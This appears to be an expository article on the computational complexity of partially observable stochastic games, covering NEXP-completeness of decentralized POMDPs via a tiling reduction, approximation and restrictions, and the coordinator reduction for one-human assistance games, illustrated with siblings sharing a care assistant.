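# The computational complexity of cooperative and general-sum partially observable stochastic games

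## Games, information and complexity classes

A partially observable stochastic game models several decision-makers who act over time, each with different information and possibly different goals. Researchers have used models in this family for robot teams, power grids and communication networks, and more recently for AI assistants and the people they serve. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers apply it to these games to determine how hard it is to work out what each player should do.

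Suppose a brother and a sister share a software assistant that books home care for their father. The sister wants more visiting hours, and the brother wants to keep the cost down. Each sibling knows how strongly they feel about this, but the assistant does not. The sister sees their father on weekdays and the brother sees him on Sundays, while the assistant has only the calendar, the bills and whatever the siblings tell it. To compute good behavior for all three, a planner would need a rule for each one that covers everything they might have seen so far. These rules also depend on one another. How the assistant should interpret a request for two extra hours depends on how readily the sister asks for extra hours, which depends on what she expects the assistant to do. Because the siblings disagree, it is also unclear what "good" should mean for the three together.

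### One family of models

A Markov decision process (MDP), the simplest member of the family, has one decision-maker who observes the full state. It consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a table $P(s,a,s')$ giving the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that move, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps the process lasts. In the example, a state might combine the father's health with the money left in the account. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a planner can ignore how the process reached the current state.

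A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds hidden state. The agent no longer sees $s$. It receives an observation $o$ from a finite set $\Omega$, with a probability $O(s,a,s',o)$ that depends on what just happened. In the definition that Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use, a policy is therefore a map from sequences of observations to actions. The agent can compress its sequence into a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule after each step:

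$$b'(s') \propto \sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a,s')\,O(s,a,s',o).$$

If the assistant thinks the father is unwell with probability 0.2, and he skips a meal with probability 0.6 when unwell and 0.1 when well, then a report of a skipped meal raises the probability that he is unwell to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, assuming his health has not changed in the meantime. The belief contains all the information from the history that matters for future decisions.

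A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several agents, each with private observations. Agent 1 has actions $A_1$ and observations $\Omega_1$, agent 2 has $A_2$ and $\Omega_2$, and the transitions depend on what both do. All agents still share a single reward, $R(s,a_1,a_2,s')$. This would be the siblings' situation if they agreed completely about their father's care but visited on different days. A joint policy gives each agent a rule that maps its own observations to its own actions. The model already covers communication, since sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) point out in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that a belief about the state is no longer enough to plan with. Each agent is also uncertain about what the others have seen and now believe, so there may be no common estimate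 for a planner to use.

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) generalizes the Dec-POMDP by giving each agent $i$ its own reward function $R_i(s,a_1,a_2,s')$. The game is a Dec-POMDP if these functions are identical, zero-sum if they sum to zero, as in chess or poker, and general-sum otherwise. The brother and sister's game is general-sum because they disagree about money and hours, but neither wants their father to go without care.

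### The assistance game

The family has a special member for assistants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a human H and a robot R in which the robot's payoff is the human's reward, though the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL); a more general name is assistance game. With $P$ for the transitions, as above, the tuple is

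$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, P, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions for the human and the robot. $\Theta$ is a set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward when the true parameter is $\theta$. Both players know the prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$, a probability distribution over the starting state and the parameter. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

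An assistance game starts with a draw of $(s_0,\theta)$ from the prior. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The game is thus a Dec-POMDP in which the only private information is $\theta$, which stays fixed during play. Economists would call $\theta$ the human's type.

In a toy example from the same paper, the human and the robot make office supplies, and $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is the relative value of a paperclip against a staple. A batch of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, so the robot should make only paperclips if it expects $\theta$ to be above 5/9, only staples if it expects $\theta$ to be below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. The human moves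 first and can make just two items, which matter mainly as evidence about $\theta$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their definition for one human. They mentioned, as an interesting extension, a robot that maximizes collective utility for several humans with possibly competing objectives. Giving each human their own parameter $\theta_i$ and reward makes the game a POSG rather than a Dec-POMDP, and someone must then choose the assistant's reward. The sum of the humans' rewards is one of many candidates.

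### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists mostly classify questions with a yes-or-no answer. To turn an optimization problem into one, they add a threshold $K$ to the description and ask whether some policy achieves an expected total reward of at least $K$. Finding the best policy can't be easier than this, because anyone who had the best policy and its value could answer the threshold question immediately. In the other direction, a series of threshold questions that halves the remaining range each time soon pins down the best achievable value. (The trick fits equilibria less well. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the plain question of whether one exists always has the answer yes, and the search for one has a class of its own, PPAD.)

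Let $n$ be the length of the description. The classes that matter here are these:

- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most $n^k$ steps, up to a constant factor, for some fixed $k$.
- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
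- **EXP** allows exponential time, $2^{n^k}$ for some fixed $k$.
- **NEXP** is the exponential version of NP. The certificate may itself be exponentially long, and the check may take exponential time.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a list significantly faster than by trying all the groups. For a NEXP problem, even writing down the certificate can take exponential time, and searching all possible certificates takes doubly exponential time, on the order of $2^{2^n}$.

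To compare problems, theorists use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that converts any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If one exists, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. "Efficient" means polynomial time here, except for P itself, where the conversion may use only logarithmic memory. (With polynomial time allowed, the conversion could simply solve the problem.)

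### Which separations have proofs

Each class in the list contains the one before it:

$$\text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXP} \subseteq \text{NEXP}.$$

Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. At least one of the first three inclusions must therefore be strict, but nobody knows which. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that P differs from NP and that EXP differs from NEXP. A padding argument connects the two beliefs. If the input to any problem in NEXP is lengthened with exponentially many blank symbols, the padded problem is in NP, because running time is now measured against the longer input. If P equaled NP, a computer could solve the padded problem in time polynomial in the padded length, which is exponential in the original length, and so EXP would equal NEXP. A proof that EXP differs from NEXP would therefore also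 prove that P differs from NP.

A NEXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For a PSPACE-complete problem, the same conclusion depends on P being different from PSPACE, which is unproved. The stronger claim that a NEXP-complete problem needs more than exponential time is also conditional, since it depends on EXP being different from NEXP.

As of December 5, 2026, P versus NP is still open. On December 3, Fortnow described it as open and said he believes the classes differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, covers the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations but reports no news on P versus NP.

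In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which raises the question of how far to trust these beliefs. ETH stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Many other hardness results assumed ETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed OpenAI's refutation with an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments.

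The refutation does not change the classes above. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is below $2^{cn}$ but still far above any polynomial. The method covers 3-SAT and its relatives with longer conditions, but gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the traveling salesman problem. The post also reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the algorithm slightly speeds up simulating any guess-and-check computation. For a NEXP problem with a check of length $2^n$, this lowers the bound from the $2^{O(2^n)}$ of brute force to about $2^{O(2^n (\log n)^3/\sqrt{n})}$, which is still doubly exponential.

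The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that proof supplies no technique for separating the ordinary classes P and NP.

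### Explicit and compact descriptions

All of these classes measure time against the length of the input, so a game's complexity depends on how it is written down. A compact description consists of the tables $P$, $R$ and $O$. An explicit description is the whole game tree, with a node for every course play could take.

A game with 11 states and two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, can be described by tables with 2,904 entries in total. The transition table has 11 × 4 × 11 = 484 entries, the reward table has another 484, and the observation table has four times as many, 1,936. These tables stay the same size however many steps the game lasts, but the game tree grows exponentially. If the tree tracks only actions and observations, each node has 16 branches, because each step has 4 combinations of actions and 4 combinations of observations. The tree has 17 nodes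 after one step, 273 after two, 4,369 after three and about 1.17 trillion after ten.

An algorithm that visits every node once runs in polynomial time if its input is the tree, but in exponential time if its input is the tables, even though the game is the same. The choice of input also changes the complexity class of team problems. Over ten steps, each agent in this example needs an action for each of the 1,023 observation sequences it could have received when it acts, so a joint policy has 2,046 entries. This is small relative to the size of the tree, so the policy serves as a short certificate and the team's threshold problem is in NP. If the input is the tables, the certificate's size relative to the input grows exponentially with the horizon, which suggests NEXP instead.

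Descriptions can be more compact still. Twenty yes-or-no variables generate 1,048,576 states, but a planner might use a few rules to describe how actions change the variables, without listing the states. For an agent that sees everything, planning from such rules is EXP-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if plans have polynomial length. With the states listed in tables, the corresponding problem is in P. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, by Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, covers many combinations of policy type and representation, with classes ranging from logarithmic to exponential space. It distinguishes "probably intractable" cases, such as the PSPACE-complete ones, from provably intractable ones. Below, Dec-POMDPs and POSGs are given as tables unless stated otherwise.

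### The baselines for a single agent

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that, for one agent and a finite horizon, the MDP problem is P-complete and the POMDP problem is PSPACE-complete.

A horizon of one million takes only seven digits to write, so a computation that goes through every step can take time exponential in the length of the input. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues avoid this by requiring the horizon to be smaller than the number of states. Without a finite horizon, finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

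An MDP is easy because a planner can work backward from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best expected reward from state $s$ with $t$ steps left, and $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$V_t(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + V_{t-1}(s')\bigr].$$

This takes about $T\,|S|^2\,|A|$ operations, or 4,840 for 11 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Because the problem is P-complete, it most likely has no highly parallel algorithm, so adding processors would not shorten the work dramatically. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that very fast parallel algorithms do exist when transitions are deterministic.

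The same backward calculation works in principle for a POMDP, with beliefs in place of states, but the number of beliefs the agent might reach grows exponentially with the horizon. A program can instead search the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, taking the best action at each choice and averaging over the observations. It stores only the current branch and a running total at each level. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

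PSPACE-hardness follows by a reduction from a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Two sides take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the problem is to decide whether the first side can make every clause true whatever the second side chooses. The POMDP picks one clause at random and never reveals it to the agent. The agent's actions set the first side's variables, and random draws that the agent observes set the second side's. At the end, the agent loses a point if the hidden clause is false. Since any clause could be the hidden one and any draws could come up, the agent has a policy with zero expected loss exactly when the first side can always succeed. The state records only the hidden clause, the current turn and whether the clause is already true, so the tables stay small.

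The walk through the tree works because a single agent remembers everything it has seen and done, so it can pick the best action at each point independently of the other points. Two agents with private observations cannot do that. The sister's decision on Friday can't depend on what her brother saw last Sunday unless he told her, so she has to make the same choice at many points of the tree. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that this constraint makes the Dec-POMDP problem NEXP-complete, even for two agents with the same goal.

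## Why a team with private observations is NEXP-complete

The theorem combines an upper bound, which places the team's threshold problem in NEXP, with a lower bound, which shows that the problem is NEXP-hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved both in 2000 for teams of two or more agents.

### Guessing a joint policy and checking it

The certificate for a "yes" answer is the joint policy itself. Take the earlier example, in which each agent has two actions and two possible observations, but with only five steps. An agent then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories when it acts, and its policy picks one of two actions for each. Each agent therefore has $2^{31}$ policies, about 2.1 billion, and the team has $2^{62}$ joint policies. With a sixth step there are 63 histories and $2^{63}$ policies per agent. In general, agent $i$ has

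$$|A_i|^{\,1+|\Omega_i|+|\Omega_i|^2+\dots+|\Omega_i|^{T-1}}$$

policies. The exponent is the number of entries in a single policy. Since it grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of policies grows doubly exponentially.

Checking one joint policy takes far less work than searching through all of them. Once both agents' rules $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are on paper, nobody has any choices left, and the rest is bookkeeping. Let $w(h_1,h_2,s)$ be the probability that the agents have seen the histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the process is in state $s$. After one more step,

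$$w(h_1o_1,\,h_2o_2,\,s') = \sum_{s} w(h_1,h_2,s)\,P(s,a_1,a_2,s')\,O(s,a_1,a_2,s',o_1,o_2),$$

where $a_1=\delta_1(h_1)$ and $a_2=\delta_2(h_2)$. Multiplying each possible move's probability by its reward and adding up gives the policy's value, which the computer compares with the threshold $K$. In the five-step game this means going through 341 pairs of histories. Because the horizon is smaller than the number of states, writing down the policy and evaluating it both take at most exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP.

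This leaves open whether some clever method could find a good joint policy without searching. The lower bound makes that unlikely.

### One decision each

Coordinating on private information is already hard when each agent acts only once. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) describes the discrete version of a team decision problem due to Marschak and Radner. Each of two agents sees a number between 1 and $N$ and picks one of $M$ options. The cost depends on both numbers and both choices, and all pairs of numbers are equally likely. The problem is to decide whether two decision rules, one for each agent, can keep the total cost over all pairs to at most $K$. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1982 that this is NP-complete, even with four options, costs of only 0 or 1, and $K=0$.

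Graph coloring illustrates why. In three-coloring, a standard NP-complete problem, the task is to decide whether three colors are enough to color a graph's $N$ points so that no line joins two points of the same color. To turn this into a team problem, suppose each agent sees one randomly chosen point and names a color. The team receives a penalty of 1 if the agents see the same point and name different colors, or if they see two ends of a line and name the same color. They can avoid a penalty on every pair of points only if both use the same valid coloring.

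The problem is hard because an agent who sees only one point must give it the same color whatever the other agent has seen. It is still in NP because the cost table lists every pair of points, so a decision rule with $N$ entries is shorter than the input. A proof of NEXP-hardness needs a game that can present exponentially many points without listing them. A Dec-POMDP can do this because observations arrive over time. For example, twenty one-bit observations are enough to identify any of a million points.

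### The tiling reduction

Bernstein and colleagues used a problem called tiling. The input is a set of tile types, a number $k$, a set $H$ of pairs of tiles that may stand side by side, and a set $V$ of pairs that may stand one above the other. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill a $2^k$ by $2^k$ grid using only these pairs, with a particular tile in the upper left corner. It is NEXP-complete because a tiling can encode a computation. Each row holds the contents of a machine's memory at one step, and the rules about neighboring tiles force each row to follow from the row above. The grid has space for exponentially many steps, though the input states only $k$, the tile types and the rules.

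The reduction turns the tiling problem into a game for two agents. The process picks two cells at random, one bit at a time. Agent 1 sees the bits of the first cell and agent 2 sees the bits of the second. Then each agent names a tile for its cell, and the game ends. The team receives 0 if the answers pass four checks, and −1 otherwise:

- If the two cells are the same, the tiles must be the same.
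- If the first cell is the upper left corner, its tile must be the required one.
- If the second cell is directly to the right of the first, the pair of tiles must be in $H$.
- If the second cell is directly below the first, the pair must be in $V$.

The reduction is efficient only if the game's tables stay small. There are $2^{4k}$ pairs of cells, so the state can't record which pair came up. It keeps only a few facts about how the two cells relate, and updates them with each new bit. For the first check, it is enough to record whether all the bits so far have matched.

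The checks on neighbors rely on how binary addition works. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the ones at its right end into zeros, turns the next zero into a one, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, 0111 becomes 1000. If the process generates the bits of two column numbers in parallel, starting from the right, the second number is one more than the first exactly when the pairs of bits are (1,0) zero or more times, then (0,1) once, then matching bits to the end. A machine with a few memory states can recognize this pattern. Even with a counter for the $4k$ bits, the number of states in the whole game is only polynomial in $k$.

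If a valid tiling exists, both agents can memorize it and answer from it, so they never incur a penalty. Conversely, if some joint policy has an expected reward of zero, the team can never receive −1, whichever pair of cells comes up, because no reward is positive. Always passing the first check means that both agents answer from the same map of cells to tiles, and always passing the other three means that this map is a valid tiling. So a joint policy with expected reward of at least zero exists exactly when a valid tiling does.

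### A grid of sixteen cells

Two cells drawn independently from a large grid are rarely equal or adjacent, so most plays of this game test nothing. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, simplified the construction before extending it to competing teams. They drop the corner requirement and draw only pairs of cells that some rule covers. With $k=2$ the grid has four rows and four columns, and there are forty such pairs:

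| What the agents see | Number of pairs | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the same cell | 16 | Same tile |
| Agent 2's cell is one column to the right of agent 1's | 12 | Pair in $H$ |
| Agent 2's cell is one row below agent 1's | 12 | Pair in $V$ |

All forty pairs are equally likely. Each agent sees four bits, two for the row and two for the column, and then names a tile. Passing gives a reward of 1, and failing gives a penalty of $2^{2k+2}$, which is 64 here. The penalty is larger than the number of pairs, so failing on even one pair makes the expected reward negative.

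The rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 3. If agent 1 sees row 1, column 1, agent 2 sees the same cell, the one to its right or the one below it, each with probability 1/3. Agent 1 can't tell which cell agent 2 sees, so its answer has to be right in all three cases.

Suppose there are two tiles, black and white, and neighbors must differ. If both agents answer from the same checkerboard, they pass all forty checks and earn 1. If the vertical rule instead allows only white above black, no valid tiling exists, because the second cell of each column would have to be black to go under a white tile and white to go over a black one. The checkerboard then fails six checks, for an expected reward of (34 − 6 × 64)/40 = −8.75. Other policies may do better, but every joint policy fails at least one check, so none can earn more than (39 − 64)/40 = −0.625.

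The proof fails if agent 1 sees both cells. Under the same rules, agent 2 can always answer "black", while agent 1 answers "black" when the cells are the same and "white" when they differ. The rules allow white to the left of black and above black, so the agents pass all forty checks and earn 1, although no tiling exists. This works because agent 1 can adapt its answer to each pair, so its answers for a given cell need not agree. The argument therefore requires that neither agent know the other's cell, though its failure here does not prove that games without this condition are easy.

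With $k=20$, the grid has about 1.1 trillion cells, and each agent's policy needs an entry for every cell. The game that tests these policies has only a few thousand states and lasts just over forty steps.

### When the pooled observations reveal everything

In the tiling game, neither agent observes the relation between the two cells. Planning might seem easier for a team whose combined observations always reveal the full state, as when the brother and sister could work out exactly how their father is doing by sharing what each has observed. This property is called joint observability, and models that have it are decentralized MDPs (Dec-MDPs).

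With three agents, joint observability does not make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding to the two-agent game a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action. The agents' pooled observations then reveal the whole state, but the third agent can't tell the others anything or affect what happens. The two-agent case with joint observability was still open in 2000, and Bernstein and colleagues proved it NEXP-complete in the 2002 journal version.

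That proof is difficult because the state can no longer contain information hidden from both agents. If the state recorded that the two cells were adjacent, at least one agent might learn this and adapt its answer, as in the example above. The new game therefore computes how the cells are related only after the agents have named their tiles. First, each agent sees its cell and names a tile. Next, each agent repeats its cell's position bit by bit, and the game uses these reports to compute whether the cells are equal or adjacent. Finally, the game checks the tiles against the rules.

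An agent might escape a check by misreporting its position. To prevent this, the process stores one randomly chosen bit of each agent's position and penalizes a report that doesn't match it. The stored bit must be visible to someone, so the process shows it to the other agent. An agent doesn't know which of its own bits is stored, so any false report risks a penalty. Since the threshold is zero and no reward is positive, a policy that meets the threshold can't risk any penalty.

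Each agent now knows one bit of the other's position. If that bit differs from the corresponding bit of its own cell, the agent knows the cells are different and can answer more freely. If the bits match, the cells may be the same, and the agent has to answer from the common tiling. This is enough for the proof because adjacent cells always share some bits. Two cells in the same row, for instance, share all the bits of the row number. Every rule about neighbors is therefore checked in some play where both agents see a matching bit.

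### Approximate solutions and endless games

The threshold in these proofs is exact, so the original tiling game gives little evidence that finding a nearly optimal policy is hard. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, two agents who always name the required corner tile can fail only if their cells are adjacent, which happens with probability of about two in a million. Their expected reward is therefore within 0.000002 of the best possible, whether or not a tiling exists. In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's version, the best expected rewards with and without a tiling differ by more than 1, but only because the penalty grows with the grid. As a share of the range of rewards, the gap still shrinks exponentially in $k$.

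Proving that approximation is hard requires a game in which every policy does clearly worse when the answer is "no". Multi-prover interactive protocols have this kind of gap. A checker puts random questions to several provers who can't communicate and who all want to convince it that a statement is true. They can almost always succeed if the statement is true, but rarely if it is false, whatever strategies they use. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that every problem in NEXP has such a protocol with two provers. The provers resemble a team with private observations, a connection that Bernstein and colleagues noted.

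Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, used these protocols to represent teams of agents and found complexity bounds that approximation cannot lower. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, summarize this as showing that even approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP remains in the NEXP range, but they don't specify the allowed error. The result can't hold for every tolerance, because any policy will do if the allowed error is as large as the whole range of possible values.

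Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied a continuous version of the one-shot team problem in which observations, decisions and costs all lie between 0 and 1 and the cost changes smoothly. The goal is to compute the optimal expected cost to within an additive error $\varepsilon$. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, with the same polynomial for every instance, exists if and only if P = NP. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a planner can divide the ranges into a fixed number of intervals and try every decision rule, but the number of rules grows exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

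If the game never ends, the exact problem is undecidable. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, and Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several optimality criteria. Joint observability does not help here either, because Bernstein and colleagues turn a POMDP into a two-agent Dec-MDP with the same best value by adding a second agent that sees the state but can't influence anything.

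Discounting makes approximation possible again, because rewards far in the future hardly count. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total, so a planner who accepts an error of 0.1 can solve a 44-step game instead. That game may still be enormous, since with two possible observations a 44-step policy has about 17.6 trillion entries. Bernstein and colleagues developed an algorithm that gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in finite time and memory. It gives each agent a finite-state controller, a set of memory nodes with rules for which action to take at each node and which node to move to after each observation. The algorithm adds nodes, then removes or adjusts them when this loses no value. It is guaranteed to finish, but it may take a long time. They also offer a heuristic version for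 practical use, which is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

### Restrictions that make planning easier

The most useful restrictions are those that shorten the policy. Goldman and Zilberstein's example is a pair of robots that have to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own location but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. The problem satisfies three conditions:

- The transitions are independent: where a robot ends up depends only on its own location and action.
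- The observations are independent: what a robot sees depends only on its own location and movement.
- The two locations together make up the whole state.

Under these conditions, a robot can't learn anything about the other robot's location from its own past, so it needs to know only its current location and the time. On a grid of 16 cells with five steps, a policy has 16 × 5 = 80 entries, compared with 69,905 if it had to cover every sequence of locations. A policy of this size is a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because the robots still share a reward and the one-shot team decision problem is a special case. The result relies on independent transitions, which are lost if both robots can push the same obstacle, and on independent observations, which are lost if one robot's flashlight changes what the other sees.

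Some versions of the meeting problem are easier still. If there is only one place to meet and every move carries the same penalty, each robot should simply take its own quickest route, and the problem is P-complete. With several meeting places, a delayed robot may do better to head for a different one, even though it can't tell the other robot. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that the problem stays P-complete if switching is never beneficial. Without the independence conditions, however, a team problem is still NEXP-complete even if it has a goal.

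Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, asked how far the conditions can be relaxed. They first considered the reverse of the robots' situation, where the team's reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards, but the agents can affect each other's transitions and observations. This problem is NEXP-complete. The proof changes the tiling game so that one agent's answer affects the other agent's state, and the penalty then depends only on that second agent's own state and action. Separating the rewards is therefore much less useful than separating the dynamics. If both are separate, the problem splits into ordinary single-agent problems.

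Allen and Zilberstein found the same for two models whose interactions seem mild. In one, agents affect each other only through particular events, such as one agent finishing a task that another needs before it can start. The problem is NEXP-complete if the number of these dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but in NP if it grows only with the logarithm of that number. In the other model, agents can affect only which actions are available to each other. In their example, two people ignore each other except that they share a rowboat for crossing a stream, so when one takes the boat, the other can't. The only previous lower bound for this model was NP-hardness, and they proved that it is NEXP-complete.

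These are all worst-case results. Allen and Zilberstein stress that specialized methods solve some interesting instances of both models in reasonable time, and they call average difficulty a vital open problem.

A planner can also require the policies to be short. Goldsmith and Mundhenk considered agents that react only to their latest observation and always respond to it in the same way. Deciding whether such a team can achieve a positive expected reward is NP-complete, the same as for a single agent under this restriction. The meeting robots lose nothing by forgetting the past, but other teams can lose a great deal. In the tiling game, for example, an agent that remembers only its last bit doesn't know which cell it has.

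Letting the agents communicate does not by itself lower the complexity, because a Dec-POMDP can already represent messages as actions and observations. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) proved that models with a separate set of messages are equivalent to Dec-POMDPs and therefore also NEXP-complete. Sending a message may reduce the team's reward, or messages may carry too little information, and a planner then has to work out what the agents should say and when, as well as what they should do.

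If messages were free and immediate and could carry everything an agent observes, the brother and sister would report every visit to each other before either made another decision. Both would then have the same history after each exchange, so a single planner could choose both actions, treating the pair of observations as one. The team problem becomes a POMDP, and its complexity drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If the pooled observations also reveal the state, it becomes an MDP, which is P-complete. An assistance game with one human is close to the shared-history case even without messages, since only $\theta$ is private.

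## Why one human and one assistant are easier to solve

Suppose the brother leaves their father's care to his sister, and she keeps a log of her visits that the assistant can read. The assistant then knows as much about their father as she does, but it doesn't know her $\theta$, which is how much she values visiting hours compared with money. She and the assistant form a Dec-POMDP, so the NEXP bound applies in principle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the one-human game reduces to a POMDP of manageable size, so the bound greatly overstates the difficulty.

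Their proof relies on a method from control theory for teams whose members share part of what they know. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) set it out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*.

### The coordinator

The planner first splits each agent's information into a common part, which every agent has, and a private part, then imagines a coordinator that sees only the common part. Because an agent's best action may depend on something only that agent knows, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might privately know. A prescription for the sister might be "ask for two more hours if visits matter a lot to you, and for none otherwise".

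Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two agents who each act once. Both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of bits an agent can see, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ strategies and the team has 256 pairs of them. A coordinator who has seen the common bit only needs to give each agent a rule that maps its private bit to an action. Each agent has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the common bit, or 32 in all. The coordinator can treat the two values separately because what the agents would have done after a 0 does not affect the outcome after a 1.

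When the game has many steps, each one goes as follows:

1. The coordinator chooses a prescription for each agent, based on the common information and its own earlier prescriptions.
2. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and acts.
3. The state changes, the agents make new observations, and they share part of what they know according to a fixed protocol.
4. The coordinator uses the newly shared data to update its belief by Bayes' rule.

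The coordinator is now the single agent in a POMDP. Its actions are prescriptions and its observations are the newly shared data. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and everything the agents know privately. As in any POMDP, the planner can work backward from the end, using the belief $b$ about this hidden state:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\gamma_1,\gamma_2} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + V_{t-1}(b') \,\big|\, b,\gamma_1,\gamma_2\bigr].$$

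Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the two prescriptions, $r$ is the reward for this step, and $b'$ is the updated belief.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because every agent has the common information and can do the coordinator's calculation to find its own prescription, as long as they all break ties in the same way. Nayyar and colleagues proved that the team's problem and the coordinator's problem are equivalent, meaning that for every joint policy of the team, the coordinator has a policy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

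The method helps more when agents keep less information private. It works well if agents share everything after a delay of a few steps, because a prescription then has to cover only the last few observations. In the tiling game, the agents never share anything, so a prescription for naming tiles is as long as a full policy.

### When only θ is private

In the one-human game, everything except $\theta$ is common information. The assistant has no private information, so its prescription is just an action $a^R$. The human's prescription is a rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to each type. The coordinator's hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, which has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ possible values, or 110 with 11 states and ten types. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include both agents' observation histories. If each agent receives one of two possible observations per step, there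 are over a million pairs of histories after ten steps.

When the human follows $\delta$ and takes action $a^H$, the belief about $\theta$ changes to

$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta(\theta)=a^H,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The transition probabilities do not appear here because they don't depend on $\theta$. The assistant rules out every type that would have acted differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose it believes that the sister cares a little about visiting hours with probability 0.5, moderately with probability 0.3 and a lot with probability 0.2. If the rule is to ask for more hours in the last two cases, a request changes these probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about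 $\theta$.

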